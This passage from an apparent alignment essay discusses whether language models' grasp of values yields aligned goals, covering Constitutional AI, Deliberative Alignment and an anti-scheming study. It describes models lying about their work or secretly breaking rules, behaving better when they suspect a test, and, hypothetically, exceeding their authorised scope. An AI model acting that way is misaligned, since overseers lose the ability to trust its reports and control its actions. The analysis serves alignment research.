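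Barnett is right that such judgements have become much easier to obtain. But a language model judges only the description it receives, and that description would be false if the camera's view were faked. In the vault example's notation, the model may approximate G well, but someone still has to supply the state s.

In the discussion under Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky objects that the hard part is getting something into a superintelligence's preferences, and that because human values are complex, there are many ways to get them slightly wrong. He says he never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. Barnett replies that he never attributed that view to Yudkowsky, and that MIRI treated specifying values and making a system care about them as two separate difficulties. One participant summarises Barnett's point as the claim that a short instruction to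 ask GPT what is good can now replace a long list of values.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answers that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Others find the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can follow every step of a system's reasoning, or even be the system doing the reasoning. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether the system would act on the answer.

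Bensinger also explains why he expects preferences to be harder to teach than facts. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, in other subjects as well as in chemistry, but a system with the wrong values can predict just as well as one with the right ones. A commenter objects that training punishes whatever developers choose to punish, so if half the examples reward decent behaviour, training will penalise indecent behaviour as much as a false belief.

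Bensinger then imagines a system that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds will help it do so. It makes diamonds throughout training, so nothing corrects its real aim. He adds that a system that has learned to like carbon atoms is under no pressure to learn the rest of the concept. The commenter thinks there is such pressure, because training corrects finer mistakes as it goes on. Both have a point, because training can correct a liking for carbon once the system is shown graphite, but it can't correct the pi-calculating system until calculating pi and making diamonds call for different actions.

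Soares replies that a model could answer ethical questions as well as a person without identifying which concepts would remain good targets for a very powerful optimiser. Few people could name such concepts directly, and he thinks the best approach may be to have a system refer to what careful people would conclude. This is close to the delegation procedure of Christiano and colleagues.

The two sides look for different evidence. Barnett asks his critics to name a kind of moral judgement that people can make and that models still won't be able to make by, say, 2028. Soares suggests training a model only on data up to and including 1990, asking it what a superintelligent machine should do, and seeing whether it proposes such an indirect goal by itself, though he considers this test only loosely relevant. Bensinger wants a concrete way to use language understanding to solve part of the aiming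 problem. A commenter who shares much of MIRI's view grants that current models already care about people's preferences to some extent. This commenter would be encouraged if nobody could trick models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters.

Turner asks how anyone knows that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Barnett's questions can't settle this, because a model that cares could give the same answers as one that doesn't. Better evidence would come from the model's behaviour under pressure, which the commenter's test looks at, and from examining what drives that behaviour.

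### Pointing at a concept inside the model

If a network already contains the right concept, developers might connect it to the system's motivation directly, instead of relying on reward to do so. Steven Byrnes proposed this in 2023 in a plan for "mediocre alignment". He considers a brain-like system with a learned model of the world and a separate part that assigns a value to each thought. Developers would wait until the system had learned the concept of human flourishing, record which parts of the world model become active when it processes the phrase, and then adjust the second part so that it assigns a very high value to this activity. The system would then favour plans that it represents as leading to human flourishing.

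This requires interpretability good enough to find the concept. The model's activity when it processes the word "diamond" may represent diamonds themselves, discussion of diamonds, or, as in Demski's bridge example, whatever people would label as diamonds. Supporters suggest choosing a simpler target, such as following a supervisor's instructions, so that less depends on finding the exact concept.

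The specification also has to stay accurate under strong optimisation. Suppose plans that really produce diamonds activate the concept at a level of 10, while bad plans activate it at 6 on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the system considers 100 bad plans, the best will typically reach about 8.5, but if it considers a million, the best will reach about 10.9 and score higher than the plans that really produce diamonds.

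Turner thinks this picture is misleading for the kind of agent he has in mind. Someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for the plan that would most strongly convince him he had done so, because he can foresee that he would end up daydreaming alone. A system that wants diamonds would likewise reject a plan to fool its own concept of a diamond, though Turner admits that it might adopt one by accident. His reply works if the system's motives guide which plans it thinks of, and if it can tell that a plan exploits an error. It doesn't apply to a system that scores millions of plans and takes the highest, or to one that can't recognise the error because it checks plans using the same faulty concept.

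### Rewards from written principles

Companies already use the concepts language models have to train them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early version. A model criticises and revises its own answers in light of written principles, then learns from the revised answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, for example the less harmful one. A reward model learns from these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward therefore depends on the judging model's understanding of "harm", and nobody defines harm in terms of the words an answer contains.

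Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It sets a few absolute limits but mostly explains why the company wants certain behaviour, in the hope that the models will apply that reasoning sensibly to new cases. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

OpenAI's method, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), has the model reason about the rules before it answers:

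1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers.
2. A judge model that can see the rules selects the best examples.
3. Developers remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers by the rules. It doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide what it is really doing.

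This comes close to what Turner recommends. If the model reasons that an answer would help someone make a weapon, refuses for that reason and earns a reward, training strengthens the link between that reason and refusing. But when the judge is right, the goals "avoid harm" and "avoid what the judge would call harm" still earn the same reward. When the judge is wrong, training favours the second goal.

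In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used the method to train two OpenAI models on principles that forbid covert actions, such as lying about their work or secretly breaking a rule. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. This suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers.

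Some of the improvement may have come from the models' belief that they were being tested. After training, their reasoning more often included statements that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself made covert actions less common. "Don't act covertly" and "don't act covertly when someone may be checking" lead to the same behaviour in a test that the model recognises.

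### When a model exceeds its authority

People also usually state in words what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose a company trains a model on written principles, including one that it should do only what its user has authorised. In tests before release, the model doesn't reliably stay within that scope.

A program can check parts of such a scope, such as whether an agent contacted a forbidden server. Other parts depend on what the user meant. A user who asks an agent to fix some code may not have said whether it can also change settings on the machine that runs it. The agent has to judge what the request implies, and a developer who wants to reward good judgement needs an evaluator who can see everything the agent did.

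Such a result would be evidence against the view that a capable model with a good command of English will reliably respect a limit stated in English. It would not show why the model failed. The model may have misunderstood the limit's scope, or lacked the information to see that an action fell outside it. It may also have understood the limit and exceeded it because training had rewarded finished tasks more consistently than restraint. The last explanation would fit Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting a preference and having it, but the result would be consistent with all three. It also would not show that the model was seeking reward for its own sake, or that training on written principles is useless, since the model might have done worse without that training.

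Developers could narrow down why a model committed violations by giving it the record of each one in a fresh conversation and asking whether the action was authorised. If the model wrongly classifies the action as authorised, it probably lacks either the concept or a relevant fact, and clearer instructions may help. If it classifies the action as unauthorised, but took that action itself with the same information, then it has the concept and training has failed to make that concept determine its actions.
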